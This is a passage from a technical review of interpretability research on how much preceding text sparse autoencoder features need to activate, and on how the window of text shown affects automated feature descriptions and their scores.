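Here x is the residual stream vector from the full prompt, x′ is the one from the truncated prompt, μ is the average residual stream over all tokens, and the bars stand for a vector's length. This measure, called mean-centred cosine similarity, is 1 when x and x′ differ from the average in the same direction. Subtracting μ matters because residual streams share a large component that would make any two of them look alike. The team suggested squaring the similarity to interpret it roughly. If the stream held 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean that about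 81 of them were shared.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers. It fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers, levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. It was below 1 even in the early layers, and with ten tokens it was still not usually close to 1. Cutting the prompt down to the current token and a start marker gave a much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even after the very first layer. So the similarity with five tokens was not simply due to each token dominating its own vector.

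Similarity also varied widely between tokens, which the averages hid. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for most tokens made of letters, notably lower for common words such as "of" and "that", and lower still for full stops, commas and newlines. The team guessed that the model has to join a fragment of a word to its neighbours before it can do much else with it, whereas at a comma it may already be gathering information about a clause longer than ten tokens. Early full stops and newlines sometimes attract attention by default and have very large activations, and the team guessed that a cut could turn an ordinary full stop into one of these. That last guess fits the mechanism Sun and colleagues later described.

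A reader objected in the comments that the plot showed no specialisation by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens rose and fell almost together, so the model seemed to use tokens five to ten places back in the same layers as tokens zero to five places back. The reader thought the plot showed only that close context matters a lot. One of the team replied that five and ten tokens are both short range, usually within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers attend less often to tokens 100 places back, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader asked why, in that case, the plot did not include longer truncations, and suggested measuring directly how far back each head attends.

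The objection seems fair about specialisation, since a plot that stops at ten tokens cannot show a difference between 20 tokens and 100. But it doesn't affect the result that matters for truncation: ten tokens were usually too few to reproduce the residual stream, especially beyond the early layers.

Cutting the context changes a feature's pre-ReLU activation by wᵢ · (x′ − x), where wᵢ is the feature's encoder weight vector and x and x′ are the model's activation vectors before and after the cut. This change can't be inferred from the overall similarity of x and x′, because it depends only on the part of their difference that lies along wᵢ. A feature can turn off when the two vectors are very similar, or keep the same activation when they are far apart.

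### Features after short and long prefixes

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied how reliably a feature fires on new texts that resemble the ones known to activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 examples from 128-token sequences and shortened each one to the activating token with ten tokens on either side. They found incidentally that many features no longer fired on their own shortened examples.

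The team kept only features that fired on at least 90% of their snippets. For Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, this excluded 51% of the features tested in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in SAEs with about a million. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting earlier activations, so the failures to fire must result from the cut at the start of the snippet. The loss of earlier words is the obvious explanation, but the shift in position and the new first token could also have contributed.

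A feature failed the test if it did not activate on as few as two of the 15 snippets, so these percentages do not mean that most features need a long prefix every time. A feature only just above its threshold in the original text can also stop activating after a small change.

Tian and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts for each remaining feature and mark the tokens where the feature should fire. The first marked token had five or fewer tokens before it in about 30% of these texts, and it began the text in 1.5%. Features failed to fire more often after short prefixes, though most of the texts still activated the feature. Three of the eight features that looked easy to interpret but never fired on the new texts may have failed because the texts began with the words that were supposed to activate them. This part of the study probably understates the effect of short prefixes,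 because the team had already removed the features that most often failed on shortened text.

An SAE can also be applied to prefixes longer than those it was trained on. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B using documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features per token had risen from 50 to 55. The error had stopped growing by about that point. The long documents came from a different collection than the training texts, so some of the increase may reflect their content.

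The SAEs would still be usable on long texts with an error of this size. But some of the features active on a token 8,000 tokens into a document may be absent when a researcher gives the model only the last 1,000 tokens. The cut changes both the model's activation and how well the SAE can describe it.

Massive activations make it harder to compare texts of different lengths. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths. They measured the share of variance the SAE failed to explain, first in total and then without the dominant direction.

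| Tokens per text | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

Judging by the total, the SAE is five times worse on the longest texts than on the shortest. In the other directions, which carry most of the information about the content, it is slightly better. SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so if that direction accounts for a share w of the variance,

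total unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained in other directions

For 128 tokens this gives 0.124 × 19.4%, or 2.4%. Short texts have more first positions per thousand tokens, which raises w and makes the total look better even though the SAE has not improved.

SAE developers deal with this in different ways. According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start markers, so the 12% increase in Llama Scope's error is unlikely to be the same illusion. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every activation to the same length. For one of these SAEs, the error in the other directions was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but the two were nearly equal after rescaling. Anyone comparing errors across context lengths needs to know which convention was used.

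### How much prefix the next prediction needs

Other researchers study how much earlier text a model needs to predict the next token. This requires only the model's output probabilities, so it works even on models whose activations are not available.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave a model the last c tokens before a chosen point, for every c from 1 to 1,023. They compared each prediction with the one from the longest context using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the information lost by using one set of probabilities in place of another:

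D(c) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p_c(w)], summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary

Here p(w) is the probability of token w given the longest context, and p_c(w) is its probability given the last c tokens. When the context grows from c − 1 to c tokens, the importance of the added token is D(c − 1) − D(c). This score depends on the text between the added token and the token being predicted. If a name appears twice, its earlier mention may get a low score because the later one already provides the information.

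In one passage, an owl swoops into a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of" birds. The prediction of "birds" improved sharply once the context was long enough to include the owl swooping in. Such jumps were rare at long range. Across eight documents and three models, the largest with about six billion parameters, most of the improvement came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, the largest model's prediction error levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their error kept falling, and they became easier to predict than common nouns at 162 tokens.

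Vakilian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models and longer texts. They looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that made the correct next token the model's first choice, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The sample contained only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. Harder tokens might need more context.

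How much context a prediction needs also depends on how closely it must match the prediction from the full text. In a second test, Vakilian and colleagues required the probabilities of all the likely next tokens to stay close to those from the full text, instead of checking only the top choice, and this took more context. Under their stricter threshold, many predictions needed only a short stretch of text, while many others, mainly from the shorter texts, needed almost the whole input.

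### Stable predictions with different features

A model can reach the same prediction from different activations, so a context long enough to preserve the prediction may be too short to preserve the features. This is inconvenient because predictions are much easier to check than features.

Suppose two features both favour "gave" as the word after "the bank", and each adds one point to the word's score per unit of activation. One responds to the edges of rivers, the other to things that might collapse. In the full text their activations are 3 and 1. After left truncation removes the mention of the river, they might be 1 and 3. The two features still add four points in total to the score for "gave", so its probability stays the same if nothing else changes. A researcher would correctly attribute the prediction mainly to the river feature when using the full text, and mainly to the collapse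 feature when using the truncated text.

Features can also change without affecting the next token because the model uses them later. The Othello model that Rofin and colleagues studied tracked squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. If a cut changed only the model's record of those squares, the model's prediction of the next move could stay the same.

The Google DeepMind test provides weak evidence that this happens in ordinary text. The residual streams from full and truncated prompts differed more in the middle layers than in the final layer. The team guessed that the middle layers hold longer-range information for predicting later tokens, and that the final layer removes it, leaving mainly what is needed to predict the next token. SAEs are usually applied to the middle layers, where truncation had the larger effect.

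If removing earlier text changes the prediction, it must have changed the final vector, since the prediction is computed from that vector alone. The feature under study may still be unaffected. To find out, a researcher has to measure the feature's activation at the same token with and without the earlier text. Using the same start marker in both runs keeps the effect of a new first token from being mistaken for the effect of the missing words.

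## The shortest context that still activates a feature

A researcher can find how much earlier text a feature needs by measuring its activation with different amounts of that text. The feature's minimal sufficient context is the shortest text that still activates it strongly enough.

"Strongly enough" has to mean something definite. Let a be the feature's activation at its peak token in the full text, and let a(s) be its activation at the same token when the model reads only from token s up to the peak. The minimal sufficient context begins at the latest s for which

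a(s) / a ≥ 0.5

The causal mask makes the text after the peak irrelevant, so the search only has to deal with what comes before.

### The N2G procedure

The figure of one half comes from N2G, short for Neuron to Graph, which Foote and colleagues introduced in April 2023. They designed it for single neurons, but it works the same way for SAE features:

1. Find the peak token in a text that strongly activates the neuron, and delete the sentences after it.
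2. Delete everything before the peak token too, and measure the activation on that token alone.
3. If the activation has fallen by more than half, restore the token just before the remaining text and measure again. Repeat until at least half the original activation has returned.
4. In the shortened text, replace one token at a time with a padding token, which is a meaningless filler, and measure the activation on the peak token each time.

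The table applies the first three steps to the river sentence, again with invented activations.

| Text the model reads | Activation on "bank" | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.9 | 12% |
| the bank | 1.2 | 16% |
| until the bank | 1.1 | 15% |
| rose until the bank | 2.6 | 35% |
| river rose until the bank | 7.0 | 95% |
| The river rose until the bank | 7.4 | 100% |

The search stops at "river rose until the bank". The fourth step then gives each earlier token k an importance score:

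importanceₖ = 1 − (activation with token k masked / activation with nothing masked)

If masking "river" lowers the feature's activation from 7.0 to 1.4, the importance of "river" is 1 − 1.4/7.0 = 0.8. If masking "rose" lowers the activation from 7.0 to 4.9, the importance of "rose" is 0.3. If masking "until" changes nothing, its importance is zero. A token has negative importance if masking it raises the activation.

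Foote and colleagues kept tokens with an importance above 0.75 and turned the others into wildcards. In this example, N2G would store the pattern "river", then any three tokens, then "bank". N2G also uses BERT to find likely substitutes for the important words, such as "stream" for "river", and tests whether they activate the neuron. The patterns from several texts form the graph, which can predict where the neuron will fire in new text.

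*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper that followed in May 2023, prints the fraction in the importance formula upside down. That formula would give "river" a score of 1 − 7.0/1.4 = −4, so the word that matters most would look least important. The paper's explanation in words matches the April formula, so the May version is probably a mistake.

### Predicting neurons in deeper layers

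Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a six-layer model with an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. For each neuron, they took the 20 training texts with the highest activations, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation reached half its maximum. They scored each graph by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted firings that were real) with recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted).

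For 50 random neurons per layer, the average F1 on firing tokens fell from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.42 in layer 5. In May the team reported results for every neuron in the model, where F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.37. They also added two simpler methods for comparison. One uses only a list of the tokens that activated the neuron, without their context. The other also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

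| Method | Precision, layer 0 | Precision, layer 5 | Recall, layer 0 | Recall, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Neurons in deeper layers may depend on more context. The precision of the token-only method fits this, since only a fifth of its predictions in layer 5 were right. But its recall also fell, which has nothing to do with context, because more of the firings in layer 5 were on tokens that had not activated the neuron in the first ten texts. Neurons in deeper layers seem to respond to a wider range of words than ten examples can cover, and this would lower N2G's score even if the neurons needed no extra context.

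A separate measurement in the May paper gives better evidence. For 100 neurons per layer, Foote and colleagues removed the earlier text one token at a time and recorded the neuron's activation on the peak token. In later layers, the average activation depended on text from further back. However, the model is small, and they tested only the texts that activated each neuron most.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a version of N2G on SAE features in GPT-2 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They were worried about descriptions that are too broad. An earlier study had found a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" still got a high score. A minimal context would include the "don't". How well the N2G patterns worked varied greatly between features. For one feature, they had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while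 for another both were about 0.05.

### Where the search can mislead

Foote and colleagues chose the 50% threshold, citing only "empirical guidance". In the river example, a threshold of 30% would have stopped the search at "rose until the bank", which leaves out the word that identifies the bank. A threshold of 95% would have kept the first "The" as well.

The search also stops at the first length that passes, but a feature's activation need not rise steadily as the text gets longer. Foote and colleagues found that activation changed smoothly with text length only when averaged over many neurons, while the activation of single neurons tended to jump. One neuron in layer 4 responded to "category: reptiles" and to "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, at varying distances. Its activation spiked wherever "idae" occurred.

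Suppose a feature has 55% of its original activation with four tokens of text, 40% with five and 90% with six or more. N2G would stop at four. A search that started from the full text and removed tokens from the left would stop at six. Both contexts are sufficient by the definition, but restoring one token to the shorter context lowers the activation to 40%, which is too low to pass the test.

Extra words can switch off many features at once. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that had up to five suitable adjectives, such as "yellow", before the noun. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, typically 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun disappeared, and more disappeared as the number of adjectives grew. In the smallest model they tested, many of the lost features were already detectable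 in earlier layers. About 80% of these had dropped to around zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative, so the adjectives had mostly removed what activated them rather than suppressing them. The study inserted words right next to the noun, whereas N2G restores them at the far end of the context, so the rates may differ for N2G.

A sufficient context may also contain unnecessary words, or leave out others that would activate the feature equally well. If the shortened text contains both "river" and "shore", and either is enough to activate the feature on "bank", masking one barely lowers the activation because the other is still there. Both words get an importance near zero and become wildcards, although masking both would remove most of the activation. Masking tokens in pairs would reveal this, but the number of runs grows quickly.

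Shortening a text can reveal only context that is already in it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by building short contexts from scratch. They gave Gemma-2-2B each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, after a start marker. One feature in layer 18 fired on 22 of them, including "Nella" and "Nei", which are Italian for "in the". In the 45 example texts available for that feature, it fired mostly on the English word "the". None of the 22 tokens appeared in those texts, so shortening the texts would never have uncovered the Italian words.

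Another feature in the same layer fired on none of the single tokens. When Liu and colleagues put "Despite" in front of them, the feature fired on 39, most strongly in "Despite soundness" and "Despite flawless". The shortest context that activates this feature is therefore two tokens, at least directly after the start marker. Another word, such as "Although", might work in place of "Despite".

Very short contexts can reveal a lot about a feature. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent describe 100 features, starting either from the single-token results or from ordinary example texts. They scored each description by whether the feature fired on new texts that matched the description and did not fire on similar texts that didn't match. The scores were 88.5% with the single tokens and 91.4% with the ordinary texts. The agent asked for further scans, with different or longer contexts, for only five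 features. But it could revise its descriptions after testing them, and before any revision the gap between the scores was wider, with 72.7% for the single tokens and 82.1% for the ordinary texts.

The shortened text may be unlike anything the model normally reads. "River rose until the bank" starts in the middle of a sentence, and its first token may become an attention sink. Padding tokens in the middle of a sentence are also unusual. A low activation may therefore be due to the unusual input rather than the missing words. As one check for this, Gao and colleagues inserted a padding token at the start to see whether the feature's activation depends on absolute position. A researcher could also replace the deleted text with unrelated sentences of the same length, which keeps every remaining token in place. She would need to try several replacements, since each would have its own effects.

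### Reasoning features that fire on a few words

Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning features with a token-injection experiment. It was based on the idea that if a feature fires on three stray words, it cannot need a whole chain of reasoning.

For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose maximum activation differed most between reasoning and web text. They then looked for the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They put three such tokens at the front of a web text, scattered them through it or swapped them for random words. In other versions they inserted two-word or three-word sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

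d = (mean with insertion − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

Each mean is the feature's maximum activation in a text, averaged over the texts. A feature's class depends on the largest effect any kind of insertion had on it. The table gives the number of features in each class for three of the combinations.

| Class | Required effect | Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general questions | Gemma-2-2B, general questions |
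|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 63 | 25 | 1 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 10 | 41 | 57 |

The Gemma-3-4B column is for layer 22. The models clearly differ, and in Gemma-2-2B most of the effects were weak.

The classes do not show whether the inserted words activate a feature as strongly as reasoning does. Ma and colleagues used the same measure for the original difference between reasoning and web text, which allows a rough comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the original difference averaged 0.85 and the effect of insertion averaged 0.91, so a few words had about as much effect as a passage of reasoning. In Gemma-2-2B on general questions, the figures were 0.60 and 0.21.

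In one combination that the team examined more closely, inserting the tokens at the front of the text had the largest effect for 70% of the features. Tokens there have almost no prefix, which suggests that many features need very little context. But tokens at the front can also influence everything after them, and a feature's maximum activation over the text does not show whether it fired on an inserted word or a later one. The tokens' position at the start of the text may also have contributed to the effect.

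Many of the remaining features, labelled "context-dependent", don't need long stretches of text to activate. In the follow-up test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate each feature. A text counted if it reached half the feature's highest activation on a set of reasoning texts, the same fraction that N2G uses. Short phrases such as "Let's break down" and "We are given" were common triggers. Gemini also reworded reasoning passages while keeping their meaning, and a rewording counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini then judged each feature, so the conclusion that none encodes reasoning depends partly on its judgement, although the activations were measured on the studied model.

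### Information carried over from earlier tokens

Short contexts may be enough for many SAE features, but the activations used to compute them contain much information from further back. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted sum of the activation vectors at 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the vector at the current token. They also found that activations vary in more independent ways later in a text, which suggests that they hold more information as context builds up.

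Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits an activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ pₜ + nₜ

The predictable part, pₜ, comes from an attention step over earlier activations. The novel part, nₜ, is a sum of a few features, as in an SAE, and covers what the predictable part leaves out. In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance in the activations, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. The predictable part seems to be large but slow to change, with most of the differences between tokens coming from the novel part.

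Standard SAEs mostly pick up the new information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half and compared each with the SAE features. The similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.36 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues could learn so much about their features from single tokens.

Individual features differ in how long their influence lasts. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely later activations line up with a feature's decoder direction after the feature has fired:

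R(τ) = (mean alignment τ tokens later − overall mean) / (mean alignment when firing − overall mean)

If the alignment averages 1 overall, 9 when the feature fires and 3 ten tokens later, then R(10) = 2/8 = 0.25, so a quarter of the rise is left. R fell more slowly in ordinary documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. A feature's past activations also helped reconstruct later activations, but only when both came from the same document.

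This does not prove that the model carries the feature's signal forward from the token where it fired, because later sentences in a document are usually about the same subject and could activate the feature again on their own. Deleting the earlier sentence and repeating the measurement would help separate the two explanations.

Luo and colleagues then built SAEs that give each feature a memory:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

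Here aₜ is the feature's activation from the current token, hₜ is the state that the decoder uses, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each feature. An activation's contribution to the state halves in about seven tokens when λ = 0.9 and in about 69 when λ = 0.99.

Most features depended on only a short context, while a small group of slow features depended on a longer one. The slow features fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and their states tracked the subject of the text. They were also harder to describe from short examples. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic descriptions scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of features and 0.89 for the fastest half.

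Deleting later text still cannot change the state at a token, because the memory runs only forwards. Deleting earlier text resets it to zero. Suppose a feature with λ = 0.99 has the same activation a at every token of a long document, and that removing earlier text leaves these activations unchanged. After n tokens of the shortened text, its state is

hₙ = (1 − λⁿ) a

The state takes 69 tokens to reach half of a. N2G would therefore report a minimal context of 69 tokens for the state, even though a single token is enough to produce the activation that feeds into it.

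## How much surrounding text to show when describing a feature

Two or three words may be enough to activate a feature, but describing it requires enough text to work out what those words have in common. Large SAEs have millions of features, so researchers usually have a second language model describe them. That model receives only a display window of text around each activation, so its description depends on what the window contains.

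### Writing and scoring a description

Researchers call this automated interpretability. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that later studies have built on:

1. Run the studied model on a large collection of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Give a language model, the explainer, some short passages with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a brief description of what they share.
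3. Give a language model, the scorer, the description and some new passages, and check how well it predicts where the feature is active.

The team ran the studied models on ten million tokens in chunks of 256. For each feature, they then showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. The estimated cost was $200 per million features.

Unlike the passages, the chunks truncate the studied model's own input. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, 15% never fired in the 256-token chunks. The share fell to 5% with 1,024-token chunks, the length used to train the SAE, so some features may need a prefix of more than 256 tokens to fire. But switching to text closer to the SAE's training data reduced the share to 1% even with short chunks, so the choice of text seems to have mattered at least as much as the chunk length.

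The two main scores treat a description as a rule for sorting passages:

- **Detection:** the scorer reads unmarked passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens.

In both cases

score = correct decisions / all decisions

Fuzzing needs some passages with wrong marks. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the procedure, explained in a July 2024 post that it made these by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens in passages that do activate the feature. When half the passages are correct, guessing scores about 0.5. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, random descriptions had a median of 0.51 on both scores.

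A description can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection. The explainer described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the description scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the scorer could see that it fitted the description. But so many passages contain such a verb that the description didn't help the scorer pick out the ones that activate the feature.

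### Display windows in current use

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the pipeline from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. That pipeline uses 21-token windows and centres the strongest examples on the peak. In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues published *SAE Interprets MoE*, which used 64-token windows. Delisle and Tan reported a pipeline the same month that cuts each passage at the token in question.

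| Pipeline | Length of window | Text after the active token |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 32 tokens | Varies, since active tokens can be anywhere |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 64 tokens | Not stated |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 33 tokens | None |

In a 21-token window centred on the peak, the last ten tokens cannot affect the feature's activation at the peak, and they take up space that could hold earlier text. The explainer in the SAEBench pipeline receives only ten tokens of the prefix, while the one used by Delisle and Tan receives up to 32. Other researchers prune each passage, as N2G does, because the strongest examples often contain redundant phrases, as Shu and colleagues note.

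Scores from different pipelines are hard to compare. In the SAEBench pipeline, the explainer reads 15 marked windows, and the scorer judges 14 other windows without marks. Four of these come from places where the feature is active and ten from random places. Most features are rarely active, so a scorer that always answered "none" would be right on about ten of the 14, or 71%. A score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive here than in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, which used equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

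The correct answer for each window comes from running the studied model on a longer text, so a window counts as active even if the word that caused the activation lies outside it. In that case, a scorer with a perfect description may still get the answer wrong.

Some prompts specify which part of the window the model should rely on. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judging prompt that labels the marked peak as the primary evidence and the unmarked text as context. This discourages descriptions based on distant words, but the prompt doesn't distinguish between text before the peak and text after it.

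### The effect of longer passages on scores

Paulo and colleagues found that the length of the passages did not significantly change the scores for the 131,000-feature SAE. At the usual 32 tokens, the median was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. A third score, which measures how well similarity to the description separates active from inactive passages, had medians between 0.65 and 0.70 across the lengths they tried. Scores varied much more between features than between lengths. At 32 tokens, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

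The team describes the changes in length as slight, so the result does not rule out an effect from much longer passages. These scores might also miss such an effect, because the scorer judges short passages too.

Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only if the text has mentioned a river, often more than 32 tokens earlier. An explainer given short passages might describe it as "the word 'bank'". The scorer then classifies 100 active passages, which all contain "bank", and 100 random inactive ones. If one token in 10,000 is "bank", a random 32-token passage has about a 0.3% chance of containing it. The description therefore scores close to 1.00, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "bank" in texts that haven't mentioned a river.

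A second explainer reads longer passages and correctly writes "the word 'bank' in texts about rivers". If only 60 of the scorer's 100 active passages show that the text is about a river, a strict scorer accepts those 60 and rejects the other 40. The correct description then scores 160/200, or 0.80, which is lower than the incomplete description's score.

Giving the scorer longer passages as well would raise the correct description's score to about 1.00, but that would only match the rival description's score. To separate the two, the scorer also needs inactive passages in which "bank" means a lender. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in certain contexts. Delisle and Tan add harder inactive passages, where a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. These would help here if a similar feature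 responds to financial banks.

The median score also might not reflect a minority of features that need more text. If one feature in 20 needed longer passages, the median would barely change. Paulo and colleagues expected their procedure to give poor descriptions of features that are active over longer contexts, and left those features for future work.

A different test by EleutherAI suggests that some descriptions omit necessary context. The group gave a language model descriptions of 300 GPT-2 features and asked it to write, for each feature, ten passages that would activate it. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the passages did not activate the feature. The group thought the writing model might have been too weak or the descriptions might have left out something essential. Detection and fuzzing can miss such omissions because the scorer only has to recognise passages, not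 supply the context itself.

For other features, almost any window is long enough. EleutherAI tested features that respond to only a few different tokens by placing those tokens among 19 random ones. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of these features still fired.

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of passages given to the explainer affects how well its descriptions score. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 when the explainer was given only the passages with the strongest activations, and 0.77 when the passages covered the full range of strengths. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a description of the concept of a buffer, which scored 0.74 on detection. The wider sample also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description scored 0.93. But a varied sample can also obscure a pattern. For a feature related to food, the description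 based on the strongest activations scored 0.89 on detection, while the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54.

### Whether to show text after the peak

A simple reason to cut the window at the peak is that the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the activation there. An explainer shown "the bank gave way" might describe the river feature, which peaks on "bank", as responding to things collapsing, although "gave way" had no effect on the activation.

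An optional part of the prompt by Paulo and colleagues shows how easily later text enters the reasoning. It gives the explainer a worked example with three marked idioms, including "till the cows come home". One listed observation is that an exclamation mark follows some of the idioms, though a later mark cannot be why a feature fired on them.

The usual scores may not reveal such mistakes. Earlier text helps predict later text, so something after the peak can be a reliable sign of the real cause before it. Suppose a feature fires on opening quotation marks, but the explainer describes it as "passages with a closing quotation mark". If the scorer's windows also extend past the peak, many of them will contain both marks, and the false description will score well. Replacing the text after the peak would reveal the problem, because the scorer's predictions would change while the activations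 at the peak stayed the same.

Cutting the text at the peak can remove useful evidence when a feature is active on several tokens. In the worked example, the feature's strengths on "till the cows come home" are 5, 5, 8, 8 and 8. Cutting at the first 8 would leave "till the cows", which is harder to recognise as an idiom. Cutting after the last active token keeps the whole phrase, and the model had read all of it by the time the feature fired on "home".

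The best reason to keep later text is that it may show what the feature helps the model write. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, though no simple property of the preceding text explains when it fires. EleutherAI describes a similar feature in Pythia, an older model. It was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, and it raised the probability of "her", "she" and "herself". An explainer given only the text up to each active token could easily miss this effect, which the next few words might reveal.

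The next words in a document are indirect evidence, though. The document's author chose them, and the model may have expected something else. A more direct method is to calculate which tokens the feature favours:

direct effect on token v = uᵥ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and uᵥ is the vector the model uses to compute token v's score from the final residual stream. Zhuo and colleagues gave their explainer the ten tokens with the highest values and the ten with the lowest, listed separately from the passages. If the feature seemed mainly about output, the explainer had to begin its label with "Say" or "Don't Say".

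Such a list can give much of the information that later text would, but it covers only the feature's direct effect on the next token. A feature that works through later layers, or affects later words, might still be easier to recognise from the text that follows. Zhuo and colleagues also warn in their prompt that the lists can be noisy, especially in early layers.

EleutherAI found that giving the explainer more information, including lists of favoured tokens, did not significantly improve its detection and fuzzing scores. But these scores measure how well a description predicts where a feature fires, so correctly describing what the feature does would improve them little.

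Wang and colleagues compared description scores with steering more directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how well a scorer could use their descriptions and by how well their features steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance. When they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation fell to about zero.

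No published study appears to have compared descriptions of the same features written with and without the text after the peak. A fair comparison would keep the amount of earlier text the same, because removing later text from a fixed-length window would make room for more earlier text, which could account for any improvement. Meanwhile, researchers could show the later text under a separate heading, so that the explainer can use it as a clue to the feature's output without treating it as a cause of its activation.

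### Descriptions that hold only in some texts

A description can fit every passage the explainer saw and still fail elsewhere. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described the content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin script. Selecting the features using English and Russian makes Serbian look worse by comparison, but this cannot explain the difference between the two scripts. Showing the explainer longer English passages would not have revealed either problem.

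The hardest features to describe seem to represent different subjects in different documents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. They tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the active member of the pair often switches when the topic changes. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call such features context-binding latents ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature).

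Gemini 2.5 Flash described one member of this pair from five passages at a time. When all five came from the same document, the descriptions were often specific, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When they came from different documents, the descriptions were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

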